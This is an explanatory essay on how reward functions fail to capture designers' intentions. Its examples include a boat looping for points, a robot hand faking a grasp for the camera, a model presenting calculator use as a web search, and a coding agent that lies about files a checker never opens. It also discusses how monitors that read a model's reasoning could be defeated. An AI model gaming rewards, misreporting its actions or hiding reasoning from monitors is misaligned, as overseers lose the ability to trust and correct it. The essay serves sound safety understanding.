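# Translating human intentions into machine-checkable reward functions

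## What a reward function is and why it has to be a program

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a program called the reward function gives the result a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that it more often does what earned high rewards. The reward function's designers have to translate a goal they can state in ordinary words, such as "the floor should be clean" or "the answer should be correct", into code whose output tracks that goal. A common failure, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming, is that the system gets high reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose.

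In the case of a robot vacuum cleaner, the robot is the agent, the thing that acts, and its policy is its current way of choosing what to do. Its makers want a clean floor. The robot can't measure cleanness, but a sensor in its intake weighs dust, so the makers write a one-line reward function that gives one point per gram. On one practice run, the robot works along the skirting board, collects 8 grams and gets 8 points. On another, it circles the middle of the room and gets 3. The training algorithm shifts the policy toward the skirting board because that run scored higher. Nothing in this procedure refers to a clean floor, but floors still get cleaner because dust in the intake is usually dust that was lying on the floor.

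But suppose the robot tips over and spills its bin. It can then collect the same 8 grams again for another 8 points, though the floor ends up no cleaner than it was before the spill. The intended reward, the score the makers would give if they saw and understood the whole case, is zero for the second collection. An edge case is an input, usually one nobody thought of, on which the program's score differs from the intended reward. The spilled bin is a false positive, a bad output that the program rewards. A false negative is a good output that the program doesn't reward, such as when the robot pushes a wet leaf out of the door and the sensor registers nothing, even though the floor is cleaner.

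The spilled bin is also an exploitable error, meaning a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. A run with one accidental spill scores 16 points instead of the usual 8, and the training algorithm treats it like any other good run.

### Rewards that a computer can check

Much of the recent work on reward functions concerns large language models, where the agent's action is a written response. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They trace the term to the published training recipe Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In RLVR, the reward comes from an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against unit tests, which feed the code chosen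 inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The checker, which many papers call a verifier, decides whether a response passes. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

For example, a question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and the answer key lists "1/2". The model writes four responses, which end in "1/2", "1/2", "0.5" and "1/4". A checker that compares characters gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Both are 0.5 here, so the four responses get +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes "1/2" more likely and penalizes the correct answer "0.5" as much as the wrong answer "1/4". If the checker had given all four responses the same reward, the differences from the average would have been zero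 and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

Opinions differ on how much can go wrong with a reward program. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where automatic checks exist: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that a database can answer, and games with a winner. It contrasts RLVR with the older practice of training a separate model to predict human ratings and using the prediction as the reward. It argues that a deterministic checker leaves no flawed reward model to hack, and that the only remaining failure is a response that passes without being genuinely correct. But that failure includes every false positive, and the guide's account omits false negatives such as the rejected "0.5". *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) sees more risk, because an executable reward is partly software, and if the software is wrong, training can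 teach the model the bug.

### Byrnes's claim

Even a carefully written reward function may have edge cases. *My AGI Threat Model*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might come to pursue goals nobody wanted. Byrnes wrote that the reward function "needs to be written (directly or indirectly) in machine code". He argued that it therefore can't draw on common-sense concepts in any straightforward way, and that there is a strong possibility of edge cases where it gives the wrong result. He tied this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Optimizing a simplified version of a goal can lead very far from the goal itself.

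The wording is careful, since "straightforward" does not rule out roundabout methods and a strong possibility of error is not a proof of it. The word "indirectly" matters because a designer can either write the scoring rule by hand or train a neural network on examples that people have labelled and use its output as the score. The second method doesn't require the designer to write a definition, but the trained network is still a program, a very long series of multiplications and additions that returns a number for any input.

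Bostrom described the same problem some years earlier in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has "happiness" among its basic terms, so the programmer must define it. If the definition uses other high-level terms, such as "enjoyment" or "human potential", those need definitions too, and eventually everything must be written in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Bostrom was writing about a utility function, which ranks whole possible worlds by how much happiness they contain. A reward function only has to score the data it receives, but it has no other information to use. The vacuum cleaner's makers, for example, had to define "clean" in terms of a dust sensor's readings.

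### A box outside the agent's understanding

In Byrnes's picture of an AGI, three components learn. A world-model predicts what will happen and learns concepts for describing it. A value function estimates how desirable things are, and a planner uses both to choose actions. A fourth component, which he calls the reward function calculator, is not learned. It sends the learning components a number and has no other role in their computation.

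The calculator differs from the rest in its input, which programmers choose. Byrnes gives as examples the state of a button on a remote control, the agent's printed answers to mathematics problems, and camera and microphone data that pass through a trained classifier. The value function works on the concepts inside the world-model. A person can like football, for example, because their world-model contains the concept of football. The calculator can therefore respond to a pattern in the sensory data that the agent has never formed a concept of. The agent might also have a view on whether it is good that the universe is infinite, which a program that reads a button cannot score.

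The same separation holds in the vacuum cleaner. After enough practice the robot's world-model may well contain something close to the everyday concept of a clean floor, since such a concept helps in predicting where dust will be. The concept lives in one box. The other box goes on weighing dust. (What the agent ends up wanting can differ again from what the calculator rewards, which is a separate problem.)

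Byrnes also predicted that most researchers would work on the learning components and leave very simple things in the fourth box, the calculator, such as getting correct answers on a set of mathematics problems. RLVR fits that description rather well. One large difference from his scenario is that a language model learns most of its behaviour by imitating human text before it receives any of this reward. For that reason, Byrnes has since treated language models as mostly outside his argument.

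### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Code computes the reward.
2. Everyday concepts such as "clean" or "helpful" are not available to that code ready-made.
3. Any stand-in for such a concept gives the wrong score somewhere.
4. Training finds the errors.

If all four premises hold, an agent that learns from such a reward will pick up some behaviour that scores well but that its designers did not want. Some of the premises are much more secure than others.

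Few people would dispute that code computes the reward. The case that comes closest to an exception is a human supervisor who presses a button to approve each action, but a program still reads the button and scores whether it was pressed. The press is a proxy for the supervisor's approval, which is itself a proxy for the action being good.

The claim about everyday concepts was close to fact in 2021. It is more debatable now, because a reward function can prompt a language model, in English, to judge whether a reply was helpful. This may give the code the concept of helpfulness itself, or only another proxy for it, though a much better one.

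A program can check some criteria exactly. It can establish with certainty that a list of numbers is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the original list. It can also detect checkmate without edge cases, because the rules of chess define it fully. The premise that a program can check only a stand-in for the intended criterion applies to concepts that people use competently without having an exact definition. For those concepts, experience supports the premise well, but no theorem proves it.

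The argument depends mostly on the premise about training, since an error that never affects the policy does no harm. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* how such errors can do harm. If p is the probability that the checker accepts a response, and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, then the probability of a correct response is p × (1 − q), assuming, as they do, that the checker never rejects a correct one. For illustration, if p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 during training while q rises from 0.1 to 0.5, average reward rises by more than half, but correct responses fall from 45 in a hundred to 40. RLVR maximizes p regardless of what share of accepted responses are wrong, so its objective does not penalize this change.

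Reward can rise while correctness falls. Moya and colleagues prove that this happens over some stretch of training exactly when, at some moment, the growing share of wrong responses among those the checker accepts lowers correctness faster than rising acceptance raises it. The proof assumes idealized, perfectly smooth training with a fixed checker, but they also produced the pattern in a real language model. Because the condition doesn't always hold, an imperfect checker makes reward hacking possible but not inevitable.

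Gupta and Joshi's survey supports a similar restriction. It finds that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas false positives that the policy can learn to trigger can stall or ruin training, sometimes even when they are rare at first. So training can find only the errors that the policy is able to reach by trying things, and "training finds the errors" is too strong. If the robot's bin has a good latch, the reward function still contains the same mistake about spilled dust, but training will never reveal it.

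### Would a clever AI not know what people meant?

Many people who first hear this argument object that it describes a stupid machine. They argue that a system clever enough to be dangerous would surely know that someone who asks for a clean floor does not want it to tip out dust and collect it again. A system that could not work out something so simple, they say, would struggle with anything difficult.

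Byrnes has since replied to this objection. He grants that the AI understands what its programmers want, but asks where in the training procedure that understanding would have an effect. The policy produces an action, the reward function takes its inputs and returns a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. None of these steps uses what the programmers intended or what the agent thinks they intended. The robot may understand their wishes very well, but that doesn't change the reward it gets for the 8 grams of spilled dust.

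An agent's better understanding of the task does not correct a wrong score, and it may lead to more wrong scores, because a more capable system makes more convincing mistakes. In one measurement that Gupta and Joshi report, a checker without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong responses at first, but only 17% as the model writing them got stronger. Such figures come from fixed sets of responses, and nobody has yet measured directly how far they understate the problem during reinforcement learning.

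An old piece of software does roughly what someone raising this objection wants. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a command on Symbolics Lisp machines called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". A user could enter it after typing something faulty, and the machine would try to work out the intended command. It succeeded surprisingly often. But DWIM was itself a program, and the machine could guess at intentions because somebody had built a procedure for guessing into the operating system. A reward function can also take account of what people mean, but only if its designers find a procedure for doing so and program it in.

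This reply is less complete now that designers can use a language model as the judge. Some system's understanding then does enter the calculation, although it need not be the agent's, and the judge's verdicts may not stay accurate when a policy trains against them. The reply also concerns scores more than behaviour. An agent might sometimes receive a wrong score and still want roughly what its designers wanted. Present-day language models mostly follow instructions as the user meant them, even though their rewards contain many mistakes. Inferring that an agent will behave badly because its reward function is flawed therefore requires a further argument about how the flaw produces the behaviour.

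### Two places where the intention gets lost

If the agent's understanding does not affect the score, the designers have to convey their intention by stating a criterion, which code then applies. Either step can fail. In a specification error, the code correctly applies a criterion that is not what the designers wanted. In a checker error, the code misapplies the stated criterion.

The coin question can show both kinds of error. The criterion is that the final answer must equal the one in the key. If the program rejects "0.5" when the key has 1/2, that is a checker error, because the two are equal. Now suppose a response argues that a coin has two sides, that today is the first of the month, and that one over two is therefore 1/2. It passes, and the code has applied the criterion correctly. Whether this is an error depends on what the designers wanted, which can't be determined from the code.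 If they only cared about answers, there is no error. If they wanted sound reasoning, this is a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi note of any correct answer that rests on flawed steps, and its source is the specification.

Once somebody notices a checker error, a programmer can repair the code to match the stated criterion. Specification errors remain even when the checker works perfectly. Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs step by step, is about as trustworthy as checkers get. It certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but as Gupta and Joshi rightly note, it can't check whether that statement captures the problem somebody had in mind.

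The line between the two can be hard to draw because designers often leave part of the criterion unstated. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* reports that math-verify, an existing checker for mathematical answers, accepts some partial answers. These are false positives under the paper's stricter rule for final answers, but under a looser rule, math-verify may be working as its programmers intended. A replacement check built on the algebra library SymPy removed these false positives by accepting a narrower range of answers. This kind of fix increases the risk of rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form, as with "0.5".

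## Choosing what the program observes

Designers choose a reward function's inputs before they write its rule, and that choice limits which rules they can write. If a good outcome and a bad outcome produce the same input, the program must give them the same score. For example, the vacuum cleaner's sensor registers 8 grams whether the dust came from the skirting board or from the robot's own spilled bin. Designers can't fix this kind of error with better code, but they can often fix it by adding a sensor. If the makers also weighed the dust leaving the bin, they could subtract a point for every gram the robot tips out.

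Most reward functions use one or more of these inputs:

| Input | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Exact positions and speeds of everything simulated | Ways in which the real world differs |
| Sensor reading | One physical quantity or one view | Other causes of the same reading |
| Final answer | Whether the result matches a key or passes a test | How the system arrived at it |
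| Whole transcript | The reasoning, tool calls and messages a model wrote | Anything the model did not write down |
| Button press | A person's approval at that moment | The person's reasons, and whatever they failed to notice |

Writing a reward function can be hard even when the program can read the simulator's state and look up where everything is. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a function that uses simulator state to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. It multiplies the speed at which the robot rolls backwards by 1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × backward speed, where effort measures how hard the motors push the joints in the direction they are already turning. These numbers are all exact, but none of them records a landing. The function took two hours to write, and OpenAI found the resulting flip a lot less elegant than one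 it got from less than an hour of human feedback.

A simulator can also give exact measurements of a world whose physics is wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a review of such failures, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

### Measuring what is available

Designers often settle for a number that somebody is already recording. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and used the game's score as the reward. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course.

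OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

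OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. It probably did for human players, since someone who wants to win picks up targets on the way. But points tracked finishing only because the players already wanted to win, and nothing in the agent's training gave it that aim.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the boat as a case of badly designed reward shaping. Shaping means giving an agent some reward for steps along the way. It leaves the best policy unchanged if it is "potential-based", meaning that the program assigns a number to each state and rewards only changes in that number. If the number were based on the distance left to the finish, the boat would gain points by getting closer and lose them by moving away, so a full circle in the lagoon would earn nothing. But the program would need the boat's position on the course, which the score doesn't include.

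*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a measurement that stands in for the intended reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise the measurement while lowering the intended reward. If policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, only trivial measurements qualify, such as one that never varies or one that ranks every policy correctly. This is because a policy's average reward is a sum weighted by how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small shift in the weights will raise one and lower the other.

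This result is less serious than it sounds, because the theorem treats a tiny loss the same as a large one and includes policies that training may never reach. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable stand-ins always exist.

### When the agent can change the input

The 2017 backflip work by OpenAI and DeepMind was mainly about training agents without a hand-written reward rule. A person watched two short video clips of the agent and picked the better one, and a reward model trained on these choices supplied the reward. In one task, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it.

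The people judging the clips knew perfectly well what grasping is. Their knowledge didn't help, because from that camera a hand around the object looked much like a hand in front of it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The judges and the criterion stayed the same. (The simulator held the exact positions of the hand and the object all along, but the judges only had the video.)

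The hand earned its reward by changing the picture instead of the object. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers commonly assume an agent's actions can't affect the task specification. That holds in a sealed simulation, but in the real world a reward function is stored on a physical computer and preferences exist in people's minds, and an agent may be able to influence either. They imagine a traffic system meant to satisfy its users' preferences. It could give people good directions or nudge them toward destinations that are easier to reach, and both would score well. An approval button has the same weakness, since an agent can get it pressed by doing good work or by misleading the person who presses it.

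### Final answers and transcripts

With language models, designers usually choose between checking the final answer and checking the transcript that led to it. Checking against an answer key takes little computation because it requires only the final answer. However, the response that reasoned from the first of the month to a probability of 1/2 got full marks because the checker's input didn't include the reasoning.

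A transcript can reveal behaviour that doesn't show in the answer. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and classifies it as reward hacking. The sum can be correct either way, so a program that received only the answer could not penalize the behaviour. It continued in later models. The accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 in GPT-5.4.

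Neither publication identifies the reward that caused it, so the cause is best treated as unconfirmed. A program that counted web-tool calls without reading them would give arithmetic in the browser the same credit as a real search, which would be enough to teach the habit. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists what appears to be the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a name that suggests a different incentive.

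The system card compares language models that monitor another model's work for safety-relevant behaviour. Monitors that read that model's reasoning, or everything it wrote, were substantially more informative than monitors limited to its actions and final outputs. Williams and colleagues found a weaker effect when they used public conversations to forecast how often misbehaviour would occur. Without the reasoning, their average error on misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

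Using a model's reasoning to compute its reward also trains that reasoning, whereas monitoring alone does not. The model could learn to write reasoning that earns approval while acting as before, and its reasoning would then reveal less than it once did. Developers who want to keep the reasoning as evidence therefore have a good reason to leave it out of the reward.

### Lying and getting caught lying

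A program that scores a full transcript is still scoring only outward behaviour. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's externally visible actions and the state of the world. He thinks this covers almost every reward function in the research literature, including those used for language models. He objects that, under such a function, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught.

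Suppose a coding agent fails at a task. It gets 0 points for admitting the failure. If it claims success, it gets −1 point if a checker catches the lie and 1 point otherwise. If the checker catches nine lies in ten, a lie earns −0.8 points on average, so training discourages lying as long as the agent can't predict which lies will pass. But if the lies that pass are all about files the checker never opens, a lie about those files always earns 1 point, and the policy with the highest reward is to lie about them and be honest about everything else.

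Byrnes expects capable agents to learn such exceptions, just as a game-playing system can learn that touching ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. He also expects the habit to grow into much more serious deception, but the scores alone don't establish that agents will generalize this way.

The alternative is a reward function that also reads the agent's internal state. For example, designers could train a classifier on a language model's activations to detect when the model represents its own statement as false. The reward function would then receive different inputs for an honest mistake and a lie, even though the two may consist of the same words.

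Byrnes thinks human brains do something similar, and in *Reward Function Design* (2025) he illustrates it with a spider. Evolution could build a circuit that produces a negative reward when a large spider is in view, but not one that directly detects a spider the person only has reason to believe is nearby. If only seeing the spider produced a negative reward, people would learn to close their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain's reward circuitry also takes input from learned predictors, so thinking about the spider is unpleasant too.

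Reading an agent's internal states does not necessarily make a reward function better. Curiosity rewards, which an agent typically receives for encountering things its own model predicted badly, already read internal states, and Byrnes thinks they make the problem harder. A lie detector would also make mistakes, and training would favour the lies it missed. Byrnes concedes that he has not explained in detail how his pessimistic argument fails for rewards that read internal states. The proposal identifies an input that behaviour-only rewards lack, but does not yet show that this input would stay reliable under training.

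### Tasks that need a memory

Even a reward function that observes everything about the present moment can't express some tasks. Reinforcement learning research mostly uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of possible sequences of states and actions. They proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

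The paper's shorter version, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, gives an example with two states and two actions that adapts easily to the vacuum cleaner. The robot visits the kitchen and then the hall, and in each room it uses either its brush or its mop. The makers want it to use each tool once per run and don't mind which room gets which.

A Markov reward gives one number to each combination of room and tool. Call the numbers K<sub>brush</sub>, K<sub>mop</sub>, H<sub>brush</sub> and H<sub>mop</sub>.

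- The acceptable runs score K<sub>brush</sub> + H<sub>mop</sub> and K<sub>mop</sub> + H<sub>brush</sub>.
- The unacceptable runs score K<sub>brush</sub> + H<sub>brush</sub> and K<sub>mop</sub> + H<sub>mop</sub>.

Both pairs of runs have the same total, because each pair contains all four numbers once. If both acceptable runs get the highest possible score, say 10, the total is 20. The unacceptable runs must also total 20, and since neither can score more than 10, both score exactly 10. A robot that uses the brush twice therefore does as well as one that does what the makers wanted, whatever numbers they choose.

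One bit of history is enough to solve this. If the state in the hall includes which tool the robot used in the kitchen, the program can give 1 point for using the other tool and 0 for using the same one.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how far this remedy extends. If a designer's preferences over whole histories satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, a number u can represent how good each history is, and the program can reward each step with the resulting change in u. If u starts at zero, these changes add up to the u of the complete history, so the agent that collects the most reward is also the one the designer prefers. However, the program may have to remember everything that has happened.

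For a Markov reward to suffice, it must also be true that an earlier step may weaken the preference between two ways of continuing but never reverse it. The two-tool task violates this condition because using the brush in the kitchen makes the mop the better choice in the hall, while using the mop in the kitchen makes the brush the better choice.

The number of possible histories grows quickly if the program needs to remember everything. Twenty choices between two tools produce about a million, and Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards defined over whole histories are a reasonable target for learning. A short summary of the history is often enough. But more memory does not help when the preferences violate the standard axioms, as some attitudes to risk do. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines such risk-sensitive tasks, along with tasks that have several objectives.

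Abel and colleagues tested how often the limit arises by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states. In nearly all their settings, a Markov reward could express only some of the sets. They take this as evidence that the limit also arises outside contrived cases. But people's goals are not random sets of policies, and the limit explains few of the well-known failures. OpenAI could have expressed what it wanted from the boat with a Markov reward that gives one point for crossing the finish line and subtracts a little for each second. A reward function that scores a language model's response also has the history of that response, unless its designers pass it only the final answer.

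### Questions to ask of a proposed input

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's makers propose replacing the dust sensor with a ceiling camera and rewarding the robot for the share of the floor that looks clean. They could ask the following questions before writing any code.

1. Which good and bad outcomes produce the same input? The floor looks equally clean whether the dust is in the bin or under the sofa.
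2. Why does the measurement track the goal now, and would it still do so if a policy were maximizing it? Floors that look clean are mostly floors that somebody has cleaned, but a robot may find cheaper ways to make them look that way.
3. Can the agent change the input directly? It might drag a rug over a stain, or knock the plug of a lamp out of its socket, in which case the score for a dark picture matters a great deal.
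4. Does the criterion depend on earlier events? A floor that was already clean earns full reward for no work. A stored picture from the start of the run would correct this.
5. Does it matter why the agent did something? It doesn't for a vacuum cleaner. It does for a language model that reports on its own work, and outward behaviour may not settle the question.
6. What else does the input require? A camera produces millions of pixels, so the makers need another program to decide which of them show a clean floor, and that program will make mistakes of its own.

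## Writing an everyday concept as an explicit rule

A reward can be wrong even when its inputs are perfect, because somebody still has to write the rule that turns them into a number. Suppose a household robot trains in a simulator, and its reward function can look up the position and condition of every object in the room. The designers want the robot to clear the table after dinner, so they begin by rewarding an empty table.

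```
# Version 1
reward = 1 if nothing is on the table, otherwise 0
```

The robot sweeps everything off the table with its arm. The plates smash, but the reward is 1 because the table is empty. So the designers add a condition about what happens to the objects.

```
# Version 2
reward = 1 if nothing is on the table, and
           nothing that started there is broken or on the floor
```

The robot drops everything into the kitchen bin, including the plates and cutlery. Nothing breaks, because the leftovers went in first. The designers now list where things belong.

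```
# Version 3
place = {dishes: dishwasher, leftovers: fridge, rubbish: bin}
reward = 1 if every object that started on the table
           is unbroken and in its place
```

This rule gives sensible scores on most evenings. But one evening a guest eats slowly, and the robot takes her plate while she is still holding her fork, because the rule gives no reward until the plate is in the dishwasher. The designers then exempt anything a person is using. A program needs a definition of "using", so they count an object as in use if someone has touched it in the last five minutes.

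```
# Version 4
reward = 1 if every object that started on the table
           is unbroken and in its place, or
           a person touched it in the last five minutes
```

Shortly before the run ends, the robot hands the dirty dishes to the guests, so every dish counts as in use. A fifth version could ignore objects that the robot handed over.

Version 4 of the rule is right on far more evenings than version 1. But each patch added everyday words, such as "unbroken" and "rubbish", that need rules of their own. It is unclear, for example, whether a plate with a chipped rim counts as broken. A patch can also create a new loophole. Version 4 lets the robot gain by handing out dishes, which earned it nothing under version 3. Stricter rules also produce more false negatives. Versions 3 and 4 both give the robot 0 if the dishwasher is full and it stacks the plates neatly by the sink.

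### The robot that flipped the brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for anything else, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. The researchers therefore added shaping rewards, including 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it.

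Popov and colleagues counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that this is only possible if the arm is holding it. One version they tried during design measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues identify the point as the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. They note that a fuller rule would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Both conditions are obvious once someone sees an upside-down brick, but they are easy to leave out beforehand because a person thinking about stacking bricks has no reason to think about turning one over.

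The arm also learned a grip that was no use for stacking. Sometimes it kept holding the brick instead of letting go, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. The arm received its reward at every step, so holding a brick throughout a 150-step run would earn 37.5 points. Stacking the bricks halfway through would earn 75 points in the second half alone, but until the arm has completed a stack, letting go has only ever reduced its reward.

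All these failures came from the added rewards. When Popov and colleagues instead started each run somewhere along the path of a controller that could already stack, the original reward of 1 for stacked bricks was enough, and every arm they trained learned the task. This fix requires a person or program that can already do the task, but it suggests that much of the trouble with hand-written rewards comes from the rewards added as hints rather than the reward for reaching the goal.

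### Why the patches keep coming

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, gave the best-known argument that patching is hopeless. He imagines a device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner wants to save their mother from a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so the owner identifies her with a photograph and asks for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

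Yudkowsky argues that an instruction looks more complete to its author than it is because people never consider plans they would find appalling. The owner objects to the explosion because it would kill her mother, but the patch bans only explosions. With enough such patches, the wish would become a giant table of verdicts on every possible course of events. The owner also cares about her mother's health and state of mind and, to a lesser degree, about the family dog, which might die fetching help. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

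Yudkowsky's argument leaves open that patching could eventually end. He says that some finite description would cover every judgement a person would make, but that nobody should expect it to be short. How much of that description a designer needs depends on what the agent can do, as with the vacuum cleaner's latched bin. The Outcome Pump can bring about nearly anything that physics allows, but the table-clearing robot cannot blow up a gas main. The argument therefore gets stronger as agents become more capable.

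In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note saying that the essay was about how much information an AI's goals would have to contain, not whether an AI could understand human values. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) discusses the related dispute over whether GPT-4 showed that alignment is easier than Yudkowsky and colleagues had thought, since it seemed to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well.

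### Cases that have no answer yet

Yudkowsky's finite description assumes that a person would have a verdict on every case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that some cases have no right verdict, which he called open texture. As *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) explains it, however tightly people define an expression, there remain possible cases, perhaps remote ones, where there is no right answer about whether it applies. Waismann's examples, listed in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, include a gigantic cat and radioactive gold.

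Open texture differs from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people use it loosely even for ordinary objects. "Gold" has open texture because, even if its use today is quite exact, people may not know whether it applies in circumstances nobody has imagined. The difference matters for patching because, as *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle* concludes, more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture.

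The word "mother" shows how a good definition can fail without anyone making a mistake. Yudkowsky's essay includes a mock-legal version of the rescue wish that defines her as "the woman who shares half my genes and gave birth to me". For most of history the same woman always met both conditions, so a designer writing the rule a century ago could have checked it against every mother alive and found no error. With a donated egg, one woman provides the genes and another gives birth, so nobody fits the definition.

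Waismann was arguing against philosophers who thought statements about physical objects could be translated completely into statements about sense experience. Reward designers attempt a similar translation when they express "the floor is clean" in sensor readings. His argument doesn't show that their translations will fail often, because the cases he had in mind are extraordinary and a robot may never meet one.

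In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) discusses a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart wrote that a general word needs "a core of settled meaning", and that around the core there will be "a penumbra of debatable cases". Logic alone can't settle the debatable cases. Somebody has to take responsibility for deciding them, and a sound decision depends on some idea of what the law ought to be.

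A judge can make that decision when the toy car turns up, but a program computes the reward without anyone making such a decision. Suppose a half-finished jigsaw is on the dinner table, and the household disagrees about whether clearing the table includes removing it. Version 3 lists no place for jigsaws. Depending on how the programmer handled missing entries, the code might skip the jigsaw, withhold all reward until it is gone, or crash, even though nobody chose that behavior with jigsaws in mind.

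Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that the difficulty isn't confined to borderline cases. He read Hart as treating interpretation mainly as a matter of what individual words refer to. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's counterexample, a truck in perfect working order that stands in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for.

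Most well-known reward failures resemble Fuller's truck more than Hart's roller skates, because it is clear how the rule's words apply. The table in version 1 was empty, and the bottom face of the flipped brick was high. These are specification errors, and designers can usually write a better rule once they see what the first one left out. Open texture is the obstacle in principle to writing an everyday concept as an explicit rule, but it explains the jigsaw case, not the smashed plates.

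### Where patching ends

Patching does end for concepts that rules fully define, as the rules of chess define checkmate. The program AlphaGo learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at every other moment. But Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem* that players have no single agreed definition of how a finished game of Go is won or lost. AlphaGo's designers used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a computable score for any game and agree with other rule sets except in rare edge cases.

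But those are disagreements between rule sets. Once the designers have chosen one, its verdict can't be wrong about who won.

When a rule and people's judgement disagree, which one they correct can show whether the rule defines the concept or only approximates it. A Go player who feels sure of having won but loses the count was wrong about the result. When version 2 rewards the robot for throwing away the plates, people still think that throwing them away is wrong, so they change the rule. Winning at Go is also easier to write as a rule because the board has only 361 points, each empty, black or white, while a dinner table could have anything on it.

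The same test explains why people can welcome surprising solutions in some domains but not others. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the flipped brick with AlphaGo's Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which astonished human experts and proved pivotal. They add that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate the good from the bad. That is true of robots and bricks, but in Go the final score separates them, because any legal way of winning is a real win.

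People can also agree to define an everyday concept by an explicit rule. A household could decide that a table is "clear" if nothing is on it at nine o'clock. They would then not need to keep patching the rule, provided they accept whatever the robot does to the plates.

An exact definition of winning may still be a poor reward to learn from. When OpenAI trained a team of agents to play the video game Dota 2, it used a weighted sum of many game signals, with weights chosen by experts on the game. Mathewson reports that an agent rewarded only for the result learned about ten times more slowly. Sony AI rewarded its Gran Turismo racing agent for progress along the track, and found that the agent would stay behind a fast opponent, where it earned plenty of reward without risking a collision. Sony's researchers then added a reward for overtaking. The game defines who wins a race, but the researchers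 had to correct their rewards for the steps toward winning, which it doesn't define.

### How people do at writing rewards

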